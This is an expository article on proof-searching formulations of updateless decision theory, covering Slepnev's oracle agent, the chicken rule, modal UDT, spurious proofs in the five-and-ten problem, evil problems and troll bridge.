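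In 2023 Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of these problems and considered most of them wide open. By then Dai had largely stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In November 2025 Dai linked to the original UDT proposal in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems Dai had tried to make clearer to other people.

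## Updateless decision theory as a program that searches for proofs

Dai's formula relies on a "mathematical intuition" that gives the consequences of each possible output, but Dai left open how it works. If the world is a deterministic program, the agent could try to prove what would follow from each option and act on the results. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev published such a model in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. In the later slides of *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, he explains that he wants to define the correct decision, "never mind the reasoning cost". He therefore gives his agent a halting oracle, a device that no real computer could contain.

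### The world, the agent and the oracle

The world is a program, U, that returns a utility. (U meant the utility function in earlier formulas.) It calls the agent, A, wherever the agent's decision matters, and A() stands for A's output. In Newcomb's problem, output 1 means taking only the opaque box and output 2 means taking both:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
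    if A() == 1:
        return box2
    else:
        return box1 + box2
```

The first call to A is the prediction, and the second is the choice itself.

A has U's source code and gets its own by quining. A can't run U to determine what it returns, because U would call A, which would run U again, and so on forever. Instead, A uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a given program ever stops. To check whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a certain sentence, A queries the oracle about a program that goes through every proof in S and stops if it finds a proof of that sentence.

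A follows three steps:

1. If S proves A() ≠ *a* for some action *a*, return *a* at once.
2. For every action *a*, find a utility *u* such that S proves "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*". If there is no such *u* for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Nesov stated it in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule is there because step 2 uses material conditionals. If A is going to take both boxes, then "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" is true because A() = 1 is false. An agent that acted on a proof of this conditional would take both boxes, which would keep it true.

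One of Slepnev's readers suggested instead that the agent ignore a conditional if S has a shorter proof that its "if" part is false. Slepnev answered that the agent's choice would then depend on details of the formal system, which can be altered to make some proofs longer. The chicken rule works regardless of proof length.

### One box and a million dollars

Slepnev proves that A takes one box by way of two lemmas.

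**Lemma 1.** *S proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000".*

Suppose A() = 1. Then the program puts 1,000,000 in box 2. The second call to A also gives 1, so U returns the contents of box 2 alone, which is 1,000,000. Now suppose A() = 2. Then box 2 is empty, and U returns 1,000 + 0. S can prove both implications from the code of U, using no fact about A except that it gives the same output each time.

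**Lemma 2.** *If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.*

Suppose S also proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". By Lemma 1, S would then prove that A() = 1 implies both U() = 42 and U() = 1,000,000. U can't return two different numbers, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would therefore find a proof that A won't take some action, and A would take that action, which might be action 2 if S also proved A() ≠ 2 and A checked that first. S would then have proved something false, which a sound system never does. The same argument rules out any other utility for action 2.

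Since S is sound, step 1 finds nothing. Step 2 finds only two values, 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both. Step 3 returns 1, so A takes one box and U returns 1,000,000.

As a reader pointed out, a program that always returns 1 would also earn the million, but it would be useless elsewhere. Slepnev's A can use the same three steps in many different worlds. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, for example, the code of U implies a payoff of 2 if A cooperates and 1 if it defects, so A cooperates.

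Nobody has to specify where A's copies are. If someone rewrites U so that the call to A is hard to recognize, but S can still prove that the new program is equivalent to the old one, S proves the same conditionals and A makes the same choice. TDT needs somebody to draw a diagram with the agent's computation in the right places, and here the search for proofs replaces the diagram. But the search detects only links that S can prove, so it misses the link to a predictor who is right 999 times in 1,000 for reasons nobody can turn into a proof.

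Slepnev admits that one can write worlds in which A gives up at step 2. He suggests that the worlds in which A does not give up are roughly the fair problems, where only the agent's action determines the payoff, but he has no strong argument for this.

### Why consistency is not enough

Slepnev's post originally said that if S proved A() ≠ 1 and A then returned 1, S would be inconsistent. A reader named Misha pointed out that S would only be unsound. S would be inconsistent only if it also proved A() = 1, which it may be unable to do.

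The order in which step 1 checks the actions matters here. Suppose it checks action 1 first. If S proves A() ≠ 1, then by the first law of the box it also proves that it proves this. From A's code, S then proves A() = 1 and contradicts itself. So for the action that A checks first, the consistency of S is enough to rule out a proof that A does not take it.

Now suppose S proves A() ≠ 2. To conclude that A returns 2, S would have to prove that the first check found nothing, meaning that S does not prove A() ≠ 1. That would be a proof of S's consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if S is consistent. S can therefore prove the false statement A() ≠ 2 and still be consistent.

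Readers of the post worked out when this happens. Let S be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, which makes S consistent but unsound, and suppose S has an accurate description of the oracle. S proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that it proves every sentence, including A() ≠ 1. From A's code, S concludes that the first check succeeds and that A() = 1, so it proves A() ≠ 2. Since S is consistent, it doesn't also prove A() ≠ 1. A's first check therefore finds nothing, its second finds the proof of A() ≠ 2, and A takes both boxes for $1,000. This reasoning doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the agent would take the second action on its list in any problem.

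Even when S is sound, it can't prove Lemma 2, because the lemma implies that certain sentences have no proof in S, and again S could prove that only by proving its own consistency. Slepnev argues outside S, in a system that can prove S sound. If S is PA, ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) is strong enough. A itself doesn't need Lemma 2, because it gets the oracle's answers without having to prove them.

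### The agent's choice as an unprovable truth

A takes one box, so the sentence "A() = 1" is true. But S can't prove it, because S would then also prove A() ≠ 2, and the chicken rule would make A return 2. A sound S also can't prove "A() = 2", since that sentence is false. So "A() = 1" is one of the true sentences that S can't prove, which must exist by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to "PA does not prove G", so a proof of G would make it false. Similarly, a proof in S that A won't take both boxes would make A take both boxes. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares the chicken rule to the standard proof that no program can solve the halting problem. That proof supposes that a universal predictor of programs exists, then constructs a program that simulates the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts.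 The universal predictor therefore can't exist. S does exist, so the argument shows only that S makes no prediction about A.

This is consistent with the fact that whenever an ordinary program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does, because A is not an ordinary program. Part of its run consists of answers from the oracle, and some of these report that S does not prove something. Nobody can check such an answer by following the computation step by step. As Slepnev puts it, the oracle ensures that "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach".

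Because S can't rule out any action, the agent can consider each one without contradiction. If adding the axiom "A() = 2" made S inconsistent, S would prove A() ≠ 2, which it doesn't. So the extended system is consistent, although its new axiom is false, and it proves U() = 1,000 but not U() = 42. This partly answers Schwarz's objection that anything follows from supposing that a function has a different output from its actual one. The objection holds in full arithmetic with the oracle's answers included, but the agent reasons in S, where each supposition has one definite payoff.

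The answer covers only suppositions about the agent's own output. It gives no meaning to "if 678 × 987 were 669168", because S refutes that. Nesov was at first excited that the rule turns any S into a set of consistent theories, one for each action, but soon found this less interesting. One could get much the same effect by replacing A with an equivalent agent that S can't analyze. But that requires finding every instance of A in a given world, and Nesov thought anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem.

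### Searching without an oracle

Slepnev and Nesov had first tried programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length. Slepnev disliked the limit because nothing in the world program determined it. Nesov later showed how to choose a limit that makes the chicken rule work.

Suppose the agent lists the proofs in S in order of length, and the two conditionals in Lemma 1 have proofs no longer than *L*. A misleading conditional such as "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" might also have a proof no longer than *L*. Combining that proof with the proof of the correct conditional for action 1 would give a proof of A() ≠ 1 only slightly longer than 2*L*. The agent therefore first checks every proof up to that length and takes any action that one of them rules out. If S is sound, the agent finds no such proof, so it cannot find a misleading conditional before it has found the correct ones and acted.

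This agent is an ordinary program, so PA proves which action it takes, but only by proofs too long for the agent to find before it acts. The drawback is that someone has to know *L*. One reader worried that raising the limit changes the agent's code, which could make the useful proofs longer too. Nesov agreed that this is possible in general, and that the designer needs a value of *L* that remains an upper bound after the change. Such a value is easy to find in Newcomb's problem, because the two proofs rely only on the code of U.

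A different modification doesn't use the chicken rule. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012; "cousin_it" is Slepnev's username) points out that step 3 requires A to tell which of two utilities is higher, which isn't always possible for real numbers, even with an oracle. The post proposes an agent that spends a fixed time listing proofs of "if A() = *a*, then U() is *at least* *u*", where *u* is a fraction or whole number, and then takes the action with the highest *u*.

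In Newcomb's problem, given enough time, the agent proves that taking one box yields at least 1,000,000. It then chooses an action with a proved minimum at least that high. Because S is sound and the agent takes that action, it receives at least that much, and only taking one box yields that much. The agent may also have proved absurdly low payoffs for actions it doesn't take, but these are too low to change its choice. It can't have proved an absurdly high payoff for an action, because it would then have taken that action and the proved statement would have been false.

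### Starting with the best outcome

The same reasoning allows a simpler program with an oracle but no explicit chicken rule. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give the agent a finite list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a finite list of actions. For each outcome in turn, the agent goes through the actions and asks the oracle whether PA proves "if A() = *a*, then this outcome occurs". It takes the first action for which the answer is yes, or a default action if there is none.

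In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, the agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. It finds none, so it looks for a proof that one of them yields 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

The chicken rule is now built into the order of the search. Suppose PA proved that the agent won't take some action *a*. PA would then prove that *a* leads to the best outcome, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. So the agent would stop during its first pass, either at *a* or at an action earlier in the list. Since PA is sound, the agent can't stop at *a*, so it must stop at an earlier action that PA proves will bring the best outcome, and it gets that outcome. A proof based on a false "if" can therefore exist only when the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

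This guarantee depends on the agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the same search to advise a different program, which always picks Low, even though High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. PA proves that this program doesn't pick Medium, and so proves that if it picks Medium, it gets 3. If the search checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium. Soares and Fallenstein found it troubling that the method fails so badly on other programs, and doubted that implication is the right way to formalize what an action would bring about.

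Agents of this type seem to need some form of the chicken rule. According to MIRI's summary, a 2014 report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen shows that, for a class of simple agents, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behavior. Löb's theorem suggests why. If PA proves the statement "if PA proves that the agent won't take *a*, then the agent won't take *a*", then PA also proves that the agent won't take *a*, however much utility *a* would yield.

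### Decisions as sentences

In 2014 Slepnev restated the model in provability logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes this as a modal logic for studying what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability. Its standard version, GL (named after Gödel and Löb), has variables for sentences, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the box. In Slepnev's restatement, the agent and the world are sentences instead of programs.

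Slepnev introduces the idea with an offer of chocolate. Let A be the sentence "the agent says yes" and U the sentence "the agent gets chocolate". The agent says yes exactly if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate:

A ↔ □(if A, then U)

Here ↔ means that PA proves the two sides equivalent. If the host gives chocolate for answering yes, then U ↔ A. "If A, then U" is then equivalent to "if A, then A", which PA proves, so A is true and the agent gets the chocolate.

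Now suppose the host gives chocolate only for a no, so that U ↔ not A. "If A, then not A" is equivalent to "not A", so the agent's sentence becomes

A ↔ □(not A)

If A were true, PA would prove "not A". By the first law of the box, it would also prove □(not A), which is equivalent to A, so PA would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA proves "not A", which makes A true. A is therefore equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, A is false, so the agent says no and gets the chocolate. PA can't prove that the agent will say no, because that would prove PA's consistency.

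Both definitions are circular, and a circular definition can have too many solutions or none. Every sentence satisfies "p ↔ p", and no sentence satisfies "p ↔ not p" unless PA is inconsistent. The fixed point theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution when p occurs on the right-hand side only inside boxes, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. There is also a mechanical method for writing the solution without p. *Fixed points in abstract provability structures* (2026) cites 1976 work by Claudio Bernardi on uniqueness and by Giovanni Sambin on an effective version of the theorem.

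The agents in this section meet the condition. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains that the world program can run the agent, so the sentences describing the world may mention the agent's action outside a box. The agent can't run the world and must reason about it through proofs, so everything it uses is inside a box. When we substitute the world's equations into the agent's, the agent's action appears on the right-hand side only inside boxes. By the theorem, the agent then has exactly one choice in each such problem, up to provable equivalence.

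### Computing the choice

Modal UDT is the best-outcome-first search written as equations of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent considers one box before both. Its first question is whether PA proves that one box leads to $1,001,000. One box in fact leads to $1,000,000, so PA proves this only if it proves that the agent won't take one box. The second question is whether PA proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000, which it does only if it proves that the agent *will* take one box. The third is whether one box leads to $1,000,000, and the answer is always yes. So the agent's rule reduces to this:

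- If □(not one box), take one box.
- Otherwise, if □(one box), take both.
- Otherwise, take one box.

We can work out the result without an oracle by evaluating the rule at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □X counts as true if X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □X is true there, as it would be if PA were inconsistent. Level 1 corresponds to a system that is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

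| Level | □(not one box) | □(one box) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True | One box |
| 1 | False | True | Both boxes |
| 2 | False | False | One box |
| 3 and above | False | False | One box |

For any sentence built only from box operators and the ordinary connectives, the values eventually stop changing. If PA is sound, they settle on the true value, so the agent takes one box. At level 1, which is the case of the unsound system described earlier, the agent takes both boxes.

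The same method can handle whole policies. In Slepnev's example, an absent-minded driver passes two identical intersections on the way home and has to go straight at the first and turn off at the second. The driver can't tell which is which, but sees a coin toss at each. The agent chooses what to do on heads and what to do on tails together. It looks first for a policy that provably gets the driver home for all four combinations of tosses, then for three of them, and so on. It finds that policies that ignore the coin never work, while going straight on one side of the coin and turning off on the other works for exactly one combination, which gives a one in four chance of getting home.

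Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff had already written a Haskell program that does calculations of this kind. They wrote it for the "modal agents" of Barasz and colleagues, which play the prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch and colleagues, 2022), the program is efficient enough to run tournaments between dozens of these agents. Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to it in February 2015.

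They ran the program on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. The program found that modal UDT takes whatever its default action is. Fallenstein and Soares had earlier worked out a different answer on a whiteboard. When they rechecked their proof, they found a mistake, and the corrected proof gave the same result as the program.

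The program calculates what agents with unlimited time for proofs would do, without searching for proofs itself. Critch and colleagues listed how long the proofs would have to be as an open problem. Some of the theory carries over to limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of Löb's theorem for them. Suppose S proves, as a single general statement, that for every sufficiently large *k*, a certain sentence about *k* is true if it has a proof of length at most *k*. Then for every sufficiently large *k*, the sentence has a proof of length at most *k*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers have also formalized games between proof-searching programs in the proof-checking language Lean, with software that automatically writes the proofs of cooperation.

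### How far the guarantee extends

In Newcomb's problem, PA can prove what each action leads to, but in other problems it may be too weak. Fallenstein showed in January 2015 that a stronger set of axioms solves this for any problem that is provably fair. A problem is provably fair if PA proves that agents who take the same action get the same outcome.

Each action in such a problem has one true outcome. If we add the full list of actions and outcomes to PA as an axiom, the agent can prove what every action leads to, so its search from the best outcome down must stop by the time it reaches the best one available. It can't stop earlier. The axiom is true, so the extended system is sound and can't prove that the action the agent takes leads to something better than it does.

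*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that the special axiom, which seems to give the agent the answer, isn't necessary. Adding a sufficiently strong statement of consistency is enough, as in PA+1, PA+2 and so on, because every sentence of the relevant kind is decided at some point in that sequence. The result also holds for the version with an explicit chicken rule. But the strength required depends on the problem, and no single choice of axioms makes the agent optimal in every fair problem.

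## How self-reference leads a proof-searching agent to the worse action

Slepnev's agent does well in Newcomb's problem because the chicken rule stops it from acting on misleading conditionals. Without a safeguard like this, an agent that chooses by proving things about itself can get a much easier decision wrong.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the agent and its world as two programs that know each other's source code. Slightly simplified, they are:

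```
def U():
    return A()

def A():
    search at length for proofs of
        "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y"
    if there is a proof with x greater than y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The world pays whatever amount the agent takes. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This is surprising because $5 is worth less than $10, so you would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

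Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, so the agent returns 5.
3. The world pays $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10. The second half of P therefore has a false "if" part, which makes it true as well.
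5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can follow it and proves "if □P, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(If the search has a time limit, "PA proves" must mean "PA proves within the limit", and step 6 needs the version of Löb's theorem for limited searches.)

PA proves nothing false here, because P is true. But the second half of P is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent can't use it to judge what the $10 is worth. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Searching longer doesn't help the agent, since it only makes finding the proof more certain.

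### What the argument assumes about the search

This program treats the two notes unequally, because it takes the $5 if it finds any proof favoring the $5 and takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this is slightly cheating. A more natural agent would look for any proof of what the two notes yield and take whichever note the proof shows to yield more. Its choice would then depend on which proof it finds first.

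In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out how the order matters for an agent with a halting oracle and no chicken rule. For each note, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one for which PA proves that taking the note yields that payoff. It then takes the note with the higher recorded payoff, or the $10 if the payoffs tie.

For each note, the agent can record only the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. Suppose PA proves a false payoff for the $10 note. PA also proves the true payoff, and together they imply that the agent won't take the $10. PA therefore proves every conditional that begins "if A() = 10", including the one with the first payoff on the list.

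Now suppose the list for the $10 begins with $0 and the list for the $5 begins with $5. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent records $0 for the $10 and $5 for the other note, and so takes the $5. PA can follow this, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, then it won't". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent won't take the $10. Other orders give different results:

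| First payoff tried for the $10 | First payoff tried for the $5 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 or $10 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $10 | Any of the three | $10 |

When both lists begin with $0, the same argument works against the $5 instead. The agent takes the $10, which is the right choice, but it does so because of a spurious proof that the $5 note is worth nothing.

The argument that the agent takes the worse action works only if PA can prove in what order the agent searches through proofs. Benson-Tilsen's derivation twice moves from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof", which is valid only if no proof of a different payoff comes first. This step can't be valid for every search order, because PA could then prove in the same way that the agent takes the $10, and would be inconsistent.

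### Short proofs first

One natural fix is for the agent to consider short proofs before long ones. This works in the simple world above, because proving that the $5 note yields $5 and the $10 note yields $10 takes only a few lines. Slepnev showed why it doesn't work in general.

Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) gave a formal example in which a helper program gives an agent a proof. The agent checks the proof and, if it validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. Otherwise, the agent works the problem out for itself. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

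The helper searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields *at most* 5. If such a proof exists, the helper finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. The agent therefore takes the worse action because of a valid proof that it has checked. Nesov commented that the helper differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs, and that such an adviser "can argue you into doing anything at all".

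A designer could build such a helper by accident. For example, the world might perform a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A natural proof that this action yields 10 must work through the whole calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it relies on the agent never taking that action. The spurious proof is then shorter, so an agent that tries short proofs first will find it first.

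A limit on proof length has the same weakness, since it may exclude the natural proof and allow the spurious one. Nesov's limit, described earlier, works because he combined it with the chicken rule and assumed that somebody knows how long the natural proofs are.

### The chicken rule and the search from the top

In the table of search orders, the agent is safe when it tries the highest payoff first. Benson-Tilsen shows that no other order is safe in general, because if the list for some action starts with a lower payoff, then in some world that action is best and the agent doesn't take it.

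The chicken rule is a version of the same strategy, since it has the same effect as starting every list with a payoff higher than any action can yield.

Both versions have drawbacks. To search from the top, the agent needs to know a highest possible payoff. The chicken rule doesn't require this, but Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that an agent should deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over neatly to agents that use probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. In one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule may give such actions only an infinitesimal probability, and the agent must then base its expectations on something it regards as almost impossible.

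### Uncertainty and experiment

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the Löbian argument often still works when the agent is a little uncertain. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the argument can still hold within that 95%. They are replying to a common objection to the problem, that no real agent is certain what it will do because its hardware might fail.

Giving an agent a small chance of taking each action also doesn't make its expectations reasonable. For example, an agent might almost always take the left of two paths, and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. An agent with damaged circuits would probably come to harm in other ways, so it expects going right to end badly and goes left. If this is its only reason for going left, it will never discover that the right-hand path is fine.

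An agent can get better evidence by exploring, which means taking each action at random now and then. Over many similar decisions, it can learn what its actions lead to, provided it can't predict when it is about to explore. But exploration shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might benefit her, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or wouldn't care about a freak event, but she wouldn't get the job if she had a habit of stealing.

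Slepnev pointed out a related difficulty with randomness in Newcomb's problem. If the same random event disturbs both the agent and the predictor's copy of it, then somebody has already told the agent where its copy is, which the proof search was supposed to discover. If separate events disturb them, the agent learns nothing about the prediction from accidentally choosing one box, so it reasons much as a CDT agent would.

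### Evil problems

Stronger axioms are another possible repair, but no single set of axioms is enough for every fair problem, because of so-called "evil" problems. The LessWrong user drnickbone described these in words, and Fallenstein restated them in provability logic in January 2015.

Any decision theory can be the victim of an evil problem, in which the outcome depends on whether the agent acts as the victim would in that same problem. An agent gets the best outcome if it acts differently from the victim and the second best if it acts the same. The victim therefore always gets the second best, while a trivial program that always takes the other action gets the best. The problem is fair in the sense used earlier, because the outcome depends only on what the agent does. It is a precise version of the game that punishes anyone who acts like Fiona.

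If the victim is modal UDT with the axioms of PA, a version with strong enough extra axioms can prove what the victim does and then take a different action. But the stronger version has its own evil problem.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory on every provably fair problem, provided its axioms can prove what the other theory does there and what payoff it gets. Evil problems don't contradict this, because PA can't prove what payoff the trivial program gets. PA easily proves which action the program takes, but the payoff also depends on what the victim does.

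If the victim chose by unobservable coin tosses, it would have some chance of taking the better action, but one can adapt the problem to reward whichever action the victim is least likely to take.

Evil problems seem a weak objection to UDT in particular, since every decision theory has one. The penalized agent also had no better choice in the sense that matters to UDT, because if its computation had given a different output, the problem would have compared the agent with that output and penalized it anyway.

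### Troll bridge

Fallenstein also found a problem in which the chicken rule leads the agent to the worse action, even though the problem doesn't include a copy of the agent. A safe action always leads to the middle outcome. A risky action leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it leads to the worst. If PA is sound, it never proves this about an action that the agent takes. Any agent that took the risky action would therefore get the best outcome, but modal UDT takes the safe one.

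Demski presented a more vivid problem of this type in *Troll Bridge* (2019), and credited the results to Sam Eisenstat. You want to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if you cross for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. You could wade through the stream instead, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

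| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

PA is consistent, so an agent that crossed would get 10. Suppose the agent searches for proofs from the best outcome down, which protects it in the five-and-ten problem. It nevertheless refuses to cross, because PA proves that crossing yields −10. PA reasons as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose that the agent does cross.
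2. The agent can always prove that staying yields 0. According to its code, it therefore crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. From this, PA gets "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" for free. The agent crosses whenever PA proves that conditional, so PA also proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
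5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So PA proves that if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", then that sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence.

The method of levels from the previous section confirms the result:

| Level | PA counts as | Agent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inconsistent | Crosses | −10 |
| 1 | Consistent | Stays | 0 |
| 2 and above | Consistent | Stays | 0 |

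The agent crosses only at level 0, where the troll blows up the bridge. The sentence "If the agent crosses, it gets −10" is therefore true at every level, so PA proves it.

An agent that searches for proofs in the stronger system PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent and that crossing yields 10, so it crosses this troll's bridge. But the same argument shows that this agent won't cross if the troll instead blows up the bridge when PA+1 is inconsistent.

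*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives Eisenstat's original version, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. Eisenstat was replying to Garrabrant's idea that one might recognize the real consequences of an action by their short proofs. If the agent searches only proofs up to some length *n*, a proof that crossing leads to the bad outcome can be short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A proof that crossing leads to the good outcome must be longer than *n*, because otherwise the agent would have found it and crossed. By Garrabrant's test, the bad outcome is therefore the real consequence of crossing.

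Eisenstat blames the inference from the agent's crossing to the success of its proof search. The inference is logically valid, but it goes backwards from an effect to its cause. Intervening in a causal diagram blocks such inferences, but Eisenstat concludes that nobody yet has a good equivalent for logic.

### Weighing the risk

An agent that acts only on proofs can't take a calculated risk, so Demski also describes one that uses probabilities. It gives probability zero to anything PA refutes. If crossing has probability zero, the agent crosses, and if staying has probability zero, it stays, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses *because* crossing had probability zero.

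Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it assigned crossing an expected utility of −10, lower than that of staying. It must therefore have crossed because it assigned crossing probability zero, so the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10.

The size of the stakes makes no difference. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing were still worth 10. It is certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed, so it doesn't weigh a small chance of an explosion against a large chance of a safe crossing.

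Demski argues that experience doesn't reliably fix the problem either. The troll can treat random exploration as another dumb reason to cross and blow up the bridge whenever the agent explores. An agent that gradually learns the probabilities of mathematical statements might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then one day find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

An agent that learns only from trial and error, without logical reasoning, can avoid this failure if it starts optimistic. It expects crossing to go well, so it crosses, gets a good result, and keeps crossing.

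### Is the refusal a mistake?

Demski doesn't criticize the first agent's decision not to cross, because the agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to its certainty that the bridge would blow up, and to its reasoning as if it could control whether PA is consistent. But he thinks the agent that uses probabilities makes an outright mistake by not crossing, because crossing would be a reasonable gamble.

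Some of Demski's readers defended the refusal. One paraphrased the first agent's argument so that it sounds sensible: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Another thought the agent was right about what kind of agent it is, because anyone who knows its source code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion.

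A third reader accepted that inference for someone watching the agent, but not for the agent while it is deciding. Demski's chess example supports this view. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She then reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so she shouldn't try it. She has used the move as evidence about her skill before working out whether it is a good move.

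In the discussion, Demski conceded that it can make sense to expect more bad moves after one that already looks bad for other reasons. But he still rejected reasoning in which a move looks bad only because of the mistakes expected to follow it. He could imagine coming to see the purely logical agent as sane, but the agent that uses probabilities still seemed completely wrong to him.

According to Demski, some supporters of proof-based UDT say that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think it controls the consistency of PA here, and that the problem is therefore unfair. By the definition of fairness used earlier, the logical version is fair, because any two agents that cross get the same payoff, but the version with probabilities is not, because the troll also looks at the agent's reason for crossing. Supporters of UDT therefore have better grounds for dismissing the version with probabilities,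 which is also the one in which refusing to cross is harder to defend.

Even so, the complaint about fairness addresses only the objection that the agent earns too little. It doesn't explain why an agent should be *certain* of an explosion when its only reason to expect one is an argument that starts from its own refusal to cross, and on this point Demski seems right.

Demski calls troll bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, an internal fault would cause harm and would also make the agent more likely to take a certain action. The agent avoids that action because it would be a sign of the fault. According to Demski, this happens because proof-based UDT and EDT both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows and seeing what follows. If he is right, replacing probabilities with proofs doesn't by itself remove the reasoning that people criticize in EDT.

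One of Demski's readers proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the troublesome proof. Demski replied that this requires a rule for when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its thinking on most subjects is likely to be poor. He prefers an agent that learns from experience what its actions lead to and keeps those expectations even when a proof contradicts them. Such an agent can cross the bridge.

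### Logics without Löb's theorem

A more drastic response is to change the logic so that Löb's theorem doesn't hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for logics of knowledge and belief, where the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" instead of "PA proves".

Ahrenbach lists four conditions that together yield the theorem:

- The language has sentences that refer to themselves.
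- The agent believes whatever follows from her beliefs.
- She believes every theorem of the logic.
- If she believes something, she believes that she believes it.

Most standard logics of belief satisfy the last three and also assume that the agent's beliefs are consistent. If we add self-referential sentences to such a logic, the agent believes a contradiction, by the same argument that derives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from Löb's theorem.

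Ahrenbach drops the fourth condition, positive introspection, and proposes two logics. In the stronger one, an agent believes something only if her beliefs don't rule out that she *knows* it. The other requires only that her evidence not rule this out. Neither logic yields Löb's theorem, and in both of them knowledge is still always true and beliefs are still consistent. However, an agent may believe something without believing that she believes it, which Ahrenbach thinks is realistic for people.

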